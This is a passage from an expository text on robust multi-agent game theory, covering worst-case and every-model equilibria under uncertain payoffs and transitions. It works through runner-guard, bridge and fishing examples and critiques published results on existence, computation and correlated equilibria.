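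If the agent learns p before betting, the better of the two bets wins with probability at least 3/4, and nature's best choice is p = 1/2. If the agent must commit to a mixture of bets first, nature can reply with a coin that always lands heads or always lands tails. The agent's best mixture is then even, and it wins with probability 1/2. The order of choice matters even though the interval for p is convex, because p affects both tosses and the probability of winning is not linear in p.

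The gap closes if nature can set the odds of the second toss after seeing the first. It can then make the first toss fair and force the second to match, so the coin lands heads twice or tails twice, each with probability 1/2. Both bets now win with probability 1/2, even if the agent knows nature's plan. The first toss correlates nature's two decisions, as a shared coin would have done for player 2 and nature in Roch and Wang's game.

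## Games in which each player fears its own worst case

The robust value protects player 1 but not player 2. That suits an engineer who controls one robot among unfamiliar agents, but not a junction where several vehicles rely on the same uncertain estimates and all of them need protection. The robust value also has no clear meaning when the players are not opponents, because there is no opposing side for nature to join. The other main convention gives each player its own adversarial nature.

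Player i then rates a strategy profile σ by its own worst case,

Wᵢ(σ) = min over P of E[Xᵢ]

where Xᵢ is player i's payoff, P ranges over the uncertainty set, and the players follow σ. A worst-case equilibrium is a profile in which no player can raise its own Wᵢ by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Each player takes the others' strategies as given and fears only the model. The minima for two players may lie at different models, so one may dread a number that the other hopes for. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, describe the result as a game with 2n players, n agents and n natures. They also let each agent decide how large its own uncertainty set is.

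The idea began with games that are played once. Harsanyi's standard treatment of uncertain payoffs assumes that players assign probabilities to the possible payoffs. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, replaced the probabilities with a bounded set of possible payoffs and proved that every finite game has a worst-case equilibrium under this model. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, extended the idea to discounted stochastic games. In 2020, Zhang and others brought it to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn strategies from experience. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, note that this work proved convergence only in the limit. Most recent papers call the solution a "robust Nash equilibrium".

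### The runner and the guard with two natures

For the doubtful left door, with its interval from 0.6 to 0.95, the runner now reckons with 0.6 and the guard with 0.95:

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 for both | 0.6 for the runner, 0.95 for the guard |
| Runner goes right | 0.6 for both | 0.1 for both |

In a mixed equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between its two actions. The runner's numbers are the same as when nature sided with the guard, so the runner is again indifferent when the guard watches left with probability 5/9. If the runner goes left with probability p, the guard's worst case is 0.6 − 0.4p when watching left and 0.1 + 0.85p when watching right, and these are equal at p = 0.4. At equilibrium, the runner's worst case is 0.378 and the guard's is 0.44.

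The equilibrium combines halves of two zero-sum games:

| | Runner goes left | Guard watches left |
|---|---|---|
| Both trust the estimate of 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| Nature works against the runner | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Nature works against the guard | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Worst-case equilibrium | 0.4 | 0.556 |

Each player's mixture has to make the other player indifferent, so it comes from the game that the other player fears. If the door's true probability is t and both play the equilibrium, the runner gets through with probability 0.271 + 0.178t. This rises from 0.378 at t = 0.6, the runner's worst case, to 0.44 at t = 0.95, the guard's worst case, so both players do better than they feared for any t in between.

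In a game with several states, each player keeps its own table of values. If nature chooses separately for every joint action, each player computes its own worst case for each joint action. The stage game is then an ordinary game with two payoff matrices, and nature drops out. Take the version in which a runner who fails at the right door may try once more. The second attempt is worth 0.378 to the runner and costs the guard 0.44, so the first attempt looks like this:

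| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 for both | 0.6 for the runner, 0.95 for the guard |
| Runner goes right | 0.751 for the runner, 0.776 for the guard | 0.44 for the runner, 0.496 for the guard |

The runner goes left with probability 0.27 and expects 0.51, while the guard watches left with probability 0.225 and fears 0.619. The gap between these values has grown from 0.06 to 0.11 because the players now disagree about the second attempt as well as the door.

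### Enemies with a common interest

The two players still want opposite things, but the game they evaluate is no longer zero-sum. In an ordinary zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoff. A worst-case equilibrium has no such property, as a variant of the single-lane bridge illustrates. Suppose vehicle 2 pays vehicle 1 an amount that depends on who goes and who waits:

| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
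|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 goes | between 0 and 5 | 3 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 2 | between 1 and 4 |

In the worst case, vehicle 1 receives 0, 3, 2 and 1 in the four cells, which are its payoffs in the original bridge game. Vehicle 2's worst case is to pay 5, 3, 2 and 4. Adding 5 to each of its payoffs, which changes none of its decisions, gives 0, 2, 3 and 1, also its original payoffs. The vehicles therefore plan as if they were playing the original bridge game, with one equilibrium in which vehicle 1 goes and receives 3 and another in which it waits and receives 2. Both vehicles want to avoid the two uncertain cells, even though one vehicle gains what the other loses whatever the true amounts are.

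Kardeş and colleagues illustrate the effect with a queue of data packets. A router admits packets to a server, and a service provider sets the server's speed. The router pays the provider more when the queue is longer, and the server may run faster or slower than the provider intended. The provider therefore fears a fast server, because it would shorten the queue, and the router fears a slow one. The intended times are 11 or 20 seconds per packet. If the true times can differ from these by up to one second, the provider counts on receiving at least 1,185.3, and the router counts on paying at most 1,192.2. If they can differ by up to nine seconds, these amounts become 1,168.8 and 1,232.9.

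In simulations with randomly varying speeds, the equilibrium strategies gave an average payment of about 1,192, roughly the same as strategies computed from the intended speeds, but with a standard deviation 1.9% to 13.7% lower. The largest reduction came with the second-widest uncertainty intervals, while the widest gave a reduction of 5.8%. Kardeş and colleagues suggest that players who prepare for very wide intervals can become too conservative.

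### What each solution is good for

A worst-case equilibrium protects a player against errors in the model, but not against other players who depart from the equilibrium. If the guard always watches right and the door is at its worst for the runner, the runner's equilibrium mixture succeeds with probability only 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.30, whereas the runner's safest mixture guarantees at least 0.378. Similarly, the guard's equilibrium mixture allows a runner who always goes left to succeed with probability up to 0.533, whereas its safest mixture limits every runner to 0.44.

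In this game the runner expects 0.378 either way, so the equilibrium gives the runner nothing in return for the weaker guarantee. In other games the equilibrium can give the runner more than the safest mixture does. Suppose the 0.9 is exact, but a guard at the right door may be distracted, so that a runner who goes right when the guard is there gets through with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. The guard plans for its worst case, 0.7, which makes watching left better whatever the runner does. The runner therefore goes right and gets through with probability 0.6, while the safest mixture guarantees only 13/30, or about 0.433. But if the guard is less cautious than the runner supposed and watches right, the runner's probability of getting through may be as low as 0.1.

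A player never expects less at a worst-case equilibrium than its robust value, because it could always switch to its safest strategy. Any payoff above that value depends on the others being as cautious as assumed. Kardeş and colleagues explicitly assume that all players know the uncertainty sets and know that everyone prepares for the worst. This is reasonable when one designer programs all the vehicles, or when an analyst wants to predict how cautious companies will behave. A runner facing an unknown guard should rely on its robust value instead.

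If the estimated payoffs are right, players at the worst-case equilibrium also have fairly little to gain by switching strategies alone. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, prove for one-shot games that a worst-case equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with the estimated payoffs. If the doubtful door works 90% of the time, the runner gets through with probability 0.431 at the equilibrium. The runner could raise this to 0.511 by always going left, and the guard could lower it to 0.42 by always watching right, so neither could gain more than 0.08 by switching alone.

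Shi and colleagues favour worst-case equilibria, arguing that they are more stable than ordinary ones. In their example, a fisher chooses between legal and illegal fishing while an officer decides whether to patrol. Legal fishing costs the fisher 1 per round. Illegal fishing costs 20 if the fisher is punished, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. After 100 punishments the fisher loses the licence. The officer prefers to patrol only if the fishing is illegal.

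The fisher breaks the law when 20p is less than 1, which means when p is below 0.05. In a city with p = 0.049, the equilibrium is illegal fishing with constant patrols, and the fisher eventually loses the licence. In a city with p = 0.051, the fisher obeys the law and the officer stays home. If both players allow for an error of 0.005 in p, the fisher in the first city plans for a worst-case cost of 20 · 0.054 = 1.08 and fishes legally, so the two cities have the same equilibrium.

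This moves the jump but does not remove it. Both players' payoffs fall as p rises, so both fear that p is higher than estimated, and the worst-case equilibrium is the ordinary equilibrium with p raised by 0.005. The fisher's behaviour now changes at an estimate of 0.045, and cities with estimates of 0.044 and 0.046 differ as sharply as the original two did. The fisher does gain a margin of safety, because any fisher who still breaks the law does so only where breaking it is worthwhile for every p in the interval.

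### Why a worst-case equilibrium exists

Kardeş and colleagues prove that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a worst-case equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state. The uncertainty sets must be closed and bounded, and nature must choose separately for each state. The proof extends Fink's argument for games with known odds:

1. Fix the other players' strategies. Player i then faces a robust MDP, and discounting ensures that each state has exactly one worst-case value for player i.
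2. Given these values, the worst-case payoff of player i's mixture in a state is the smallest of many expressions, one for each model, and each is linear in the mixture. A minimum of linear functions is concave. So if two mixtures are both best, every average of them is best too.
3. The values change continuously with the other players' strategies, so a limit of best replies is again a best reply.
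4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to any rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty convex set of points in it, provided that limits behave as in step 3. It says that some point belongs to its own assigned set. Here, that point is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

Step 2 works because nature opposes the player choosing the mixture. It can fail when nature helps that player, as it did when player 2 and nature shared a goal but could not coordinate.

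The equilibrium still exists when some players trust the estimates, because the proof can treat such a player as having an uncertainty set with a single model. McMahan and colleagues also point out that a player gains nothing from using memory against opponents without memory, since it faces only a robust MDP. Kardeş and colleagues left open whether the players lose anything when none of them uses memory.

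### When only the long-run average counts

With average rewards, step 3 can fail. Suppose a guard earns 1 a day at a good post, and leaving it means moving forever to a post that pays nothing. A guard who never leaves averages 1 a day, but one who leaves with any fixed positive probability each day averages 0, because the move eventually happens. An arbitrarily small change in strategy can therefore make the average payoff jump from 1 to 0, whereas the discounted payoff would change continuously.

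Roch and Wang prove that a worst-case equilibrium exists in strategies that depend only on the state if either of two conditions holds. In both cases, they assume that the uncertainty set is closed, bounded and convex, and that nature chooses separately for each joint action.

The stricter condition is irreducibility. Whatever fixed actions the players choose in each state, and whichever model is true, play must be able to get from every state to every other. The guard's posts violate this, since there is no way back. The long-run average is then the same from every starting state, and a lone agent's best average g satisfies

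V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) − g + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ]

Roch and Wang show that this equation has only one solution, up to a constant added to every value V(s). They also correct an earlier proof that such equations can be solved. Under irreducibility, play keeps returning to every state, so a strategy is optimal exactly when it uses only maximising actions in every state. The optimal strategies therefore form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

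The weaker condition allows some states that play leaves for good, as long as this happens under every strategy. Among the remaining states, each player must be able to move play from any state to any other by some strategy of its own, whatever fixed strategies the others use and whichever model is true. For each player against any fixed opponents, the equation above must also have a single solution, again apart from a constant.

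A strategy can now be optimal even if it prescribes bad actions in states that the game soon leaves, because a few bad rounds do not affect the average. Roch and Wang therefore apply the fixed-point theorem only to strategies that maximise in every state. These are all best replies, so a fixed point among them is still an equilibrium.

Under irreducibility, any limit of discounted worst-case equilibria as the discount factor approaches 1 is a worst-case equilibrium for the long-run average. Solving a single discounted game with a factor close enough to 1 therefore gives an approximate equilibrium for the average.

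### Fear as a penalty

A player's worst-case payoff at a strategy profile is its estimated payoff minus the largest loss that errors could cause there. For the doubtful door, with an estimate of 0.9, the runner subtracts 0.3 · p(1 − q) from its estimated payoff, and the guard adds 0.05 · p(1 − q) to what it expects to concede. Machine-learning practitioners often add such penalties deliberately to help learning algorithms converge, a technique called regularisation.

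McMahan and colleagues prove that when the payoffs are uncertain and nature chooses separately for each state and each player, the worst-case equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the penalised game with the estimated payoffs. This result holds for games with a time limit, under mild conditions on the uncertainty set. They prove a similar result for uncertain transitions, where the penalty also depends on the value of later states.

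The shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. If every entry of a payoff table can be off by the same amount, the loss is the same for all mixtures, and the equilibrium does not change. Suppose instead that each door may be better or worse than estimated by an amount that does not depend on the guard, u₁ for the left door and u₂ for the right, with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 0.01. The worst errors then cost the runner

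0.1 · √(p² + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.1 for a runner who always takes the same door and about 0.071 for one who mixes evenly. The penalty encourages the runner to spread the risk.

The best-known regulariser is entropy, which measures how evenly a mixture x is spread. An entropy bonus adds τ · Σ x(a) log(1/x(a)) to the payoff, where τ is a positive constant. McMahan and colleagues match this bonus to an uncertainty set that depends on the player's own mixture, but their example has the wrong sign. It lets the reward for action a fall by up to τ log(1/x(a)), so the worst case subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. With τ = 1 and an even mixture of two actions, the regularised payoff is 0.69 above the estimated payoff, but the worst case in their example is 0.69 below it.

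Reversing the sign restores the equivalence. Once a constant that affects no decision is subtracted, nature may reduce the reward for an action by more when the player uses that action more often. Entropy regularisation therefore guards against a nature that punishes predictable players, rather than against a fixed error in the estimates.

### When the equilibrium is easy to find

The bridge with uncertain payments is an example of a general construction. Any two-player game with payoffs A(i, j) and B(i, j) can be turned into a zero-sum game in which player 2 pays player 1 an uncertain amount between A(i, j) and c − B(i, j), where the constant c is large enough that A(i, j) ≤ c − B(i, j) in every cell. Player 1's worst case is A(i, j), and player 2's is B(i, j) − c. Subtracting a constant doesn't change player 2's preferences, so the worst-case equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original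 game. An algorithm that found worst-case equilibria for all zero-sum games with interval payoffs would therefore find Nash equilibria for all two-player games.

McMahan and colleagues use this idea to prove that finding a worst-case equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even in a zero-sum game with one state, one step and separate uncertainty for every joint action. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest of them. If the rewards are exact and only the transitions are uncertain, the problem is already hard with two states and two steps. A single linear program can compute the robust value of a one-step game with the same intervals.

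The difficulty comes from penalties such as 0.3 · p(1 − q), which multiply the two players' probabilities. McMahan and colleagues identify an easier class of zero-sum games in which each player's penalty is a function of its own mixture plus a function of the other's. A player cannot influence the second function, so it does not affect the player's decisions. An algorithm can solve the remaining zero-sum game with penalties in polynomial time if the penalty functions are strongly convex and easy to compute.

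The uncertainty u₁, u₂ about the doors has this structure. Both players' penalties depend only on the runner's mixture, so the guard can ignore its own penalty. They can therefore both solve the zero-sum game whose payoff is the estimated probability minus the runner's penalty. The runner still goes left with probability 5/12, and the guard watches left with probability 0.686 instead of 0.667. The runner's worst-case value is 0.362 and the guard's is 0.505.

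Letting the players coordinate also avoids the hardness. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a suggested action from a shared random source, and no player gains by departing from the suggestion. For example, a traffic light at the bridge could let each vehicle go first half the time. Shi and colleagues define worst-case versions of such equilibria, which a linear program can find at each state in polynomial time.

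Much of the work since 2024 concerns how much data a program needs to learn a worst-case equilibrium. Roch and Wang list four such papers, including *Minimax-optimal multi-agent robust reinforcement learning* by Jiao and Li and a 2025 sequel by Shi and others, *Breaking the curse of multiagency in robust multi-agent reinforcement learning*. For irreducible games with average rewards, Roch and Wang propose an algorithm that never has to solve a game exactly. For each strategy profile, they add up how far the actions each player uses fall short of its best ones. This total is zero only at a worst-case equilibrium, and the algorithm adjusts the strategies to reduce a smoothed version of it. They prove that the algorithm settles at a point where small changes no longer help, but that point need not be an equilibrium.

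## Equilibria that must hold under every model

At a worst-case equilibrium, a player who learns the true odds may want to change its strategy. If the doubtful left door works 90% of the time, for example, the runner would do better by always going left. The stricter "robust Nash equilibrium" of He and Parker rules this out, because it is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium under every model in the uncertainty set. Other papers use the same name for worst-case equilibria, so "every-model equilibrium" is a clearer term.

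Write uᵢ(σ, P) for player i's expected payoff when the players follow σ and P is the true model, and σ′ for the profile in which player i alone has switched to another strategy. The two notions impose these conditions, for every player and every switch:

- Worst-case equilibrium: min over P of uᵢ(σ, P) ≥ min over P of uᵢ(σ′, P)
- Every-model equilibrium: min over P of [ uᵢ(σ, P) − uᵢ(σ′, P) ] ≥ 0

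The worst-case condition compares two minima, which may occur under different models, while the every-model condition compares payoffs under the same model. An every-model equilibrium is also a worst-case equilibrium, because a strategy whose payoff is at least as high as another's under every model also has at least as high a worst-case payoff. However, a worst-case equilibrium is often not an every-model equilibrium.

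He and Parker cite Aghassi and Bertsimas for the every-model equilibrium, but that work defines a weaker notion, as Crespi and colleagues explain. Its existence theorem therefore does not cover every-model equilibria, which may not exist even in very small games.

Where an equilibrium that holds under every model exists, it is attractive because the players don't have to agree on how cautious to be, and none of them has a reason to switch strategies after learning the true probabilities. The version with a tolerance ε requires only that no player can gain more than ε by switching, whichever model is true. For games without a time limit, He and Parker use this version because some of these games, such as Hide-or-Run, have no exact equilibrium even when the probabilities are certain. They also require the condition to hold from every state of the game, not just the first.

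### Why mixed equilibria break

A player is willing to mix actions only if they are equally good for it. A small change in the odds usually makes one of them better, and the player would then prefer to always take that one.

In the runner and guard game, let x be the runner's chance of getting through the left door when the guard watches the right one. Solving the indifference conditions for a general x gives

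- the runner goes left with probability 0.5/(x + 0.3),
- the guard watches left with probability (x − 0.1)/(x + 0.3).

As x rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the first probability falls from 0.556 to 0.4 and the second rises from 0.556 to 0.68. The equilibrium is unique for each x in this range, so no profile is an equilibrium for two different values of x. The game therefore has no every-model equilibrium, although each model has an equilibrium.

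The same thing happens in any one-step game with separate intervals for the payoffs. If a player mixes, its payoff must be exact in every cell that play can reach, because nature could otherwise change one of these payoffs without changing the others. A player can still mix if the uncertainties are suitably linked. For instance, if poor light raised all four of the runner's chances by the same unknown amount, neither player's comparison between its two actions would change.

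Pure equilibria are more robust to model error than mixed ones. In the variant where a runner who goes left gets past a guard at the left door with probability 0.65, suppose the runner always goes left and the guard always watches left. The runner's chance of getting past would drop to 0.6 by going right, and the guard would let the runner past with probability x instead of 0.65 by watching right. This pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium for every x of at least 0.65. Similarly, at the single-lane bridge, one vehicle goes and the other waits, and each would lose 2 by switching, so this remains an equilibrium as long as no payoff is off by more than 1.

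A tolerance helps with mixed equilibria, but it has to grow with the intervals. The next table gives the most that either player could gain by switching, over all x between 0.6 and 0.95:

| Runner goes left | Guard watches left | Equilibrium for | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.556 | 0.556 | x = 0.6 | 0.086 |
| 0.417 | 0.667 | x = 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | x = 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 0.49 | 0.64 | no x | 0.04 |

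The last pair is close to the best compromise, and no pair brings the gain much below 0.04. Narrower intervals reduce the gain proportionally. If x lies within d of 0.9, no player can gain more than about 0.28d by deviating from the ordinary equilibrium for 0.9, which is about 0.003 for d = 0.01. So a profile that satisfies the condition within a given tolerance exists once the estimates are accurate enough, but it may not exist for the intervals a planner has.

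### The same difficulty with one player

A game can lack an equilibrium that holds under every model even when only one player's action affects the transitions, as He and Parker's example shows. Player 2 has two actions, which take it to its target with probabilities p and q, both uncertain. If player 2 picks the first action with probability α, it reaches the target with probability αp + (1 − α)q. The first action is best when p is larger, and the second is best when q is larger. Since nature can make either one larger, no α is best in every model. In a companion example, the second action can never reach the target, so the first is best for every possible p and the equilibrium exists.

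The delivery robot is in the same position. Route A succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and route B with probability between 0.4 and 0.9. The robust planner takes A because its worst case is better, but if the true values are 0.5 and 0.9, B would have been the better choice. For a lone agent, the every-model condition limits regret, the difference between what the agent gets and what it could have got if it knew the model. Always taking A risks a regret of 0.4, and always taking B risks 0.3. If the robot takes A with probability 3/7, its regret is at most about 0.17, which is the smallest tolerance for which the condition can hold. The robot therefore has a reason to randomise, which it did not have when it was only maximising its worst-case probability of success.

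The every-model condition therefore changes the planner's aim as well as strengthening it. Worst-case planning guards against low payoffs, while the every-model condition ensures that no player could have done better by deviating alone, whichever model is true. A profile can satisfy this condition and still give very low payoffs under some models.

### Do the two aims agree when the players are enemies?

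He and Parker say that every-model equilibria in a zero-sum game coincide with pairs of robust optimal strategies. Their Theorem 2 uses the adversarial expansion, the ordinary game in which player 2 also makes nature's choices. According to the theorem, a profile is an every-model equilibrium of the interval game exactly when the corresponding profile is a Nash equilibrium of the expansion.

The runner and guard game is a counterexample. The robust optimal pair is 5/9 for the runner and 5/9 for the guard, with a robust value of 0.378. Suppose the left door is in fact at its best, so x = 0.95. Then:

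- The runner gets through with probability 0.464 if both follow the pair.
- A runner who always goes left gets through with probability 5/9 · 0.2 + 4/9 · 0.95 = 0.533, a gain of 0.069.
- A guard who always watches left cuts the runner's chance to 0.6 − 0.4 · 5/9 = 0.378, a gain of 0.086.

Both players want to switch, so the strategy pair is not an equilibrium under every model. It is an equilibrium at x = 0.6, the model that nature picks against the runner.

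One direction of the theorem is correct. If neither player can gain by switching strategies under any model, neither can gain in the expansion, because the difference between two strategies' worst-case values is at least the smallest difference between their values under any single model. So if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that holds under every model, that equilibrium is a pair of robust optimal strategies.

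The error is in the proof of the other direction. He and Parker suppose that the profile is not an every-model equilibrium, so some switch helps player 1 under some model P. They conclude that this switch would raise the robust value, contradicting its definition. But the robust value is the worst case over all models, which a gain under one model need not improve. Switching to always going left gains 0.069 at x = 0.95 but nothing at x = 0.6, where player 1 still gets 0.378. They make the same mistake earlier in the paper, where they describe a property that holds under every model as "equivalently" one that holds under the worst model for the given profile.

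The robust value is unaffected. It equals the value of the expansion by a separate result, Corollary 1, and the recursion computes that value whether or not Theorem 2 is true. The text cites Theorem 2 to justify solving the expansion, but the corollary is enough. However, a user can't expect that in the real game both players will stick to the strategies the program returns.

### A nature that dislikes the total

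When the players are not enemies, nature has no obvious side to join. A game may also have several every-model equilibria, and the players need some way to choose among them. He and Parker settle both matters with the players' total payoff, or social welfare. Nature minimises the total, and a robust welfare-optimal equilibrium is the every-model equilibrium whose total is highest in nature's worst case:

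max over every-model equilibria σ of min over P of [ u₁(σ, P) + u₂(σ, P) ]

They consider letting the players resolve the uncertainty but reject it. If one player controlled the odds, the model would attribute to that player things it doesn't decide, which seems unfair to the other. If the players shared control, they would need a principled way to coordinate. Using the total also makes it easier to check that the calculation has converged. Several equilibria may share the best total but divide it differently, so the individual payoffs can jump between iterations, while the best total is a single number.

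Another advantage is that one model applies to both players, so their payoffs can occur together. At the worst-case equilibrium of the runner and guard, the runner assumed a payoff of 0.378 and the guard assumed 0.44, but these cannot both occur.

A nature that minimises the players' total payoff can still choose the model that is best for one of them. Suppose a joint action leads to state C, worth 3 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, or to state D, worth 1 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and that each state must get between 0.3 and 0.7 of the probability. The totals are 3 and 5, so nature gives C probability 0.7. Player 1 then expects 0.7 · 3 + 0.3 · 1 = 2.4, the most it could get under any model. Player 1's worst case is 0.3 · 3 + 0.7 · 1 = 1.6. He and Parker report each player's payoff at the model that minimises the total, so the reported payoff may be higher than what that player is guaranteed.

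Nature's choice also depends on the units of payoff. If we record player 2's payoffs in a currency worth four times as much, state D is worth 1 to each player, its total falls to 2, and nature switches to favouring D, even though neither player's preferences have changed. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero, so this nature is indifferent between all models. The general theory therefore does not include the zero-sum theory as a special case, and the two need separate constructions.

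These objections apply to the choice among equilibria and to their payoffs. They don't affect the equilibrium condition, because it must hold under every model regardless of nature's objective.

### Finding these equilibria with a third player

For games that are not zero-sum, He and Parker build a three-player expansion. It works like the zero-sum one, except that nature is a separate player whose payoff is the negative of the sum of the other two players' payoffs. They restrict the method to games in which each player's target is certain to be reached eventually, however the players behave.

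Every every-model equilibrium is an equilibrium of this expansion. The two players cannot gain by switching under nature's chosen model, because they cannot gain under any, and nature is already minimising the total. But the expansion can have other equilibria too, as in this one-shot example from He and Parker, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.4:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
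| Player 1 plays A | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.2 and 0.7 | 2p and 1 − p |

If both play B, their total payoff is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2 and the payoffs are 0.4 and 0.8. Player 1 would get only 0.2 by switching and player 2 only 0.7, so (B, B) is an equilibrium of the expansion. At p = 0.4, however, player 2 gets 0.6 and would gain 0.1 by switching to A.

The mistake would be harmless in this example, because both playing A is an equilibrium under every model and has a higher total. But if playing A together gave each player only 0.5, both playing B would have the higher total, 1.2 against 1, and a program that checked only the expansion would recommend it even though it is not an equilibrium at p = 0.4.

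He and Parker therefore add a filter. At each state, one round of their method does the following:

1. For each joint action, find the distribution that minimises the average total worth of the next state, by the greedy filling used for zero-sum games.
2. Use these distributions to compute each player's own expected payoff, which gives two payoff matrices.
3. List the equilibria of the resulting two-player game.
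4. Discard those that fail under some other model.
5. Among the rest, keep the one with the highest total.

Nature only has to minimise a sum, so it is no longer a player after the first step, and the program does not have to solve a general three-player game, which is much harder.

The fourth step rests on He and Parker's Lemma 5. A profile is an every-model equilibrium with tolerance ε exactly when no player can gain more than ε under any model by switching to a pure strategy. Checking pure strategies is enough because a player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. To find one player's largest gain over all models, they fix the other player's strategy and treat the first player as the agent in an interval MDP, which they call the deviation IMDP. Its payoff is the agent's gain, so the largest gain is its most optimistic value, where nature picks the transition probabilities in the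 agent's favour.

In a one-shot game, nature raises the payoffs in the cells that a player would move to and lowers those in the cells the player would leave. When both players choose B in the example, player 2 would gain 0.7 − (1 − p) by switching. This gain is largest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.1, so the filter discards the profile for any tolerance below 0.1.

In longer games, a player can also gain from a switch because it leads to better states later. The reward that He and Parker define for the deviation IMDP in their appendix appears to count only the difference in immediate rewards. The last step of the proof that it gives the right gain replaces the new strategy with the old one, so the terms for later states cancel when they should not. In the example with no every-model equilibrium, all of player 2's gain comes from the transitions, so the test as printed would miss it. Lemma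 5 remains the right standard, but a correct test must include the change in the value of later states, which itself depends on the model.

The program lists exact equilibria of the two-player game, so it can miss a profile that meets the condition within a tolerance but is not an exact equilibrium for any model. In the runner and guard game with a tolerance of 0.05, the equilibria at the two ends of the interval both fail, while the compromise pair of 0.49 and 0.64 passes. The program stops when no profile survives the filter, but this does not prove that no acceptable profile exists.

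The other limit, which arises even without uncertainty, is that the recursion can miss the equilibrium with the highest total. At each state it keeps the equilibrium with the best total, assuming that the players will also play the best one later, but expecting a worse one later can deter a player from a choice that lowers the total. Suppose player 1 can stop the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 5, or continue to a state where the two players must match. Matching on one action gives each player 3, matching on another gives each 1, and failing to match gives both 0. The recursion selects the equilibrium where each gets 3, so player 1 continues and the total is 6. If the players expected to match on the worse action, player 1 would stop and the total would be 7. These strategies also form an equilibrium from every state.

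In He and Parker's experiments, the program returned an equilibrium for each of the main benchmarks. For two robots that must reach their goals in limited time without colliding, letting each uncertain probability vary by 0.01 lowered the best total of their success probabilities from 1.55 to 1.50 on a grid of size 4, from 0.92 to 0.84 on size 8, and from 0.49 to 0.40 on size 12. These losses are similar to those in the zero-sum version. Because of the doubt about the printed test, the results are better evidence for the totals than for the claim that each profile is stable under every model.

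### Coordinated play

Mixed equilibria are fragile because each player is indifferent between the actions it mixes, but a correlated equilibrium can randomise without making anyone indifferent. One example is the traffic light at the single-lane bridge, which lets each vehicle go first half the time. A vehicle with a green light gets 3 by going and 1 by waiting, and a vehicle with a red light gets 2 by waiting and 0 by going. Both strictly prefer to obey, and they still do if every payoff is off by almost 1. When the vehicles mix independently, each goes with probability 1/2 and is indifferent, so any error in its payoffs can upset the equilibrium. They also earn only 1.5 each, compared with 2.5 with the light.

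An every-model version is easy to state for a one-shot game with separate intervals. Let z(a, c) be the probability that the coordinator recommends a to player 1 and c to player 2. Player 1 should follow the recommendation a and not switch to b, whatever the model, if

Σ z(a, c) · [ low(a, c) − high(b, c) ] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over player 2's actions, and "low" and "high" are the ends of the interval for player 1's payoff. Player 2 has conditions of the same kind. They are all linear in z, so a linear program can find the best z or show that there is none. In a game with several states, the same test with lower and upper bounds on what later states are worth is sufficient, though stricter than necessary.

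Coordination doesn't help the runner and guard, because these conditions have no solution with the doubtful door. A signal is useful only if it tells a player something about what the other will do, and opponents have no reason to follow signals that reveal their own moves.

He and Parker mention robust correlated equilibria only as future work. A close relative is the subject of Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*. They study one-shot games in which a coordinator, such as an air traffic service that assigns landing sites, knows the players' costs only roughly. The error in what a player gains by disobeying is random with a normal distribution. The coordinator chooses a confidence level and requires that each recommendation be worth following with at least that probability. For each recommendation and each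 alternative action, the condition is

m + k · s · π ≤ 0

Here m is the estimated gain from disobeying the recommendation times the probability π that the coordinator makes it, s is the standard deviation of the error, and k depends on the confidence level (about 1.64 for 95%).

For the traffic light, π is 1/2 and disobeying lowers a player's payoff by 2, so m is −1. The light meets the condition at 95% confidence if s is at most about 1.2. A mixed Nash equilibrium has m = 0 for every action that a player uses, so any random error, however small, makes it fail at every confidence level above one half. The same indifference makes it fail against a hostile nature.

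The problem remains a linear program, but a higher confidence level leaves fewer recommendations to choose from. Im and colleagues found that their method cut the realised cost by up to 35% at intermediate levels, but that raising the level further did not always help. They also derive that the errors most worth reducing are large, affect recommendations the coordinator makes often, and bear on a constraint that limits the outcome.

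Neyman finds a similar advantage for coordinated play when the uncertainty is about how much the players care about the future. He looks for one strategy profile that is an approximate equilibrium for every time preference in a small set, with payoffs that hardly vary across the set. For any tolerance, such profiles exist in all finite two-player games if the set is small enough. Whether they always exist with three or more players is an open question. If a coordinator can send private signals at every stage, such profiles exist in every finite game, and the coordinator can adjust its plan smoothly as the estimated preferences change. This works because a coordinator can choose at random between two approximate equilibria and the result is still an approximate equilibrium, which is not guaranteed when players average their own strategies independently.

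## What robustness costs in computation and data

All the algorithms described so far work in rounds that each cover every state, so their running time is the time per round multiplied by the number of rounds. Intervals add little to the running time in zero-sum games, but can multiply it by several hundred in other games. If the planner has to learn the intervals from play, it can need millions of trials, even in a game with four states.

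### The work in one round

Nature's part of a round is the same in every model. For each action or joint action, the program runs the greedy filling once, and sorting the |S| possible next states for it takes time proportional to |S| log |S|. The rest of the round depends on the model:

| Model | Work at one state | With ten actions per player |
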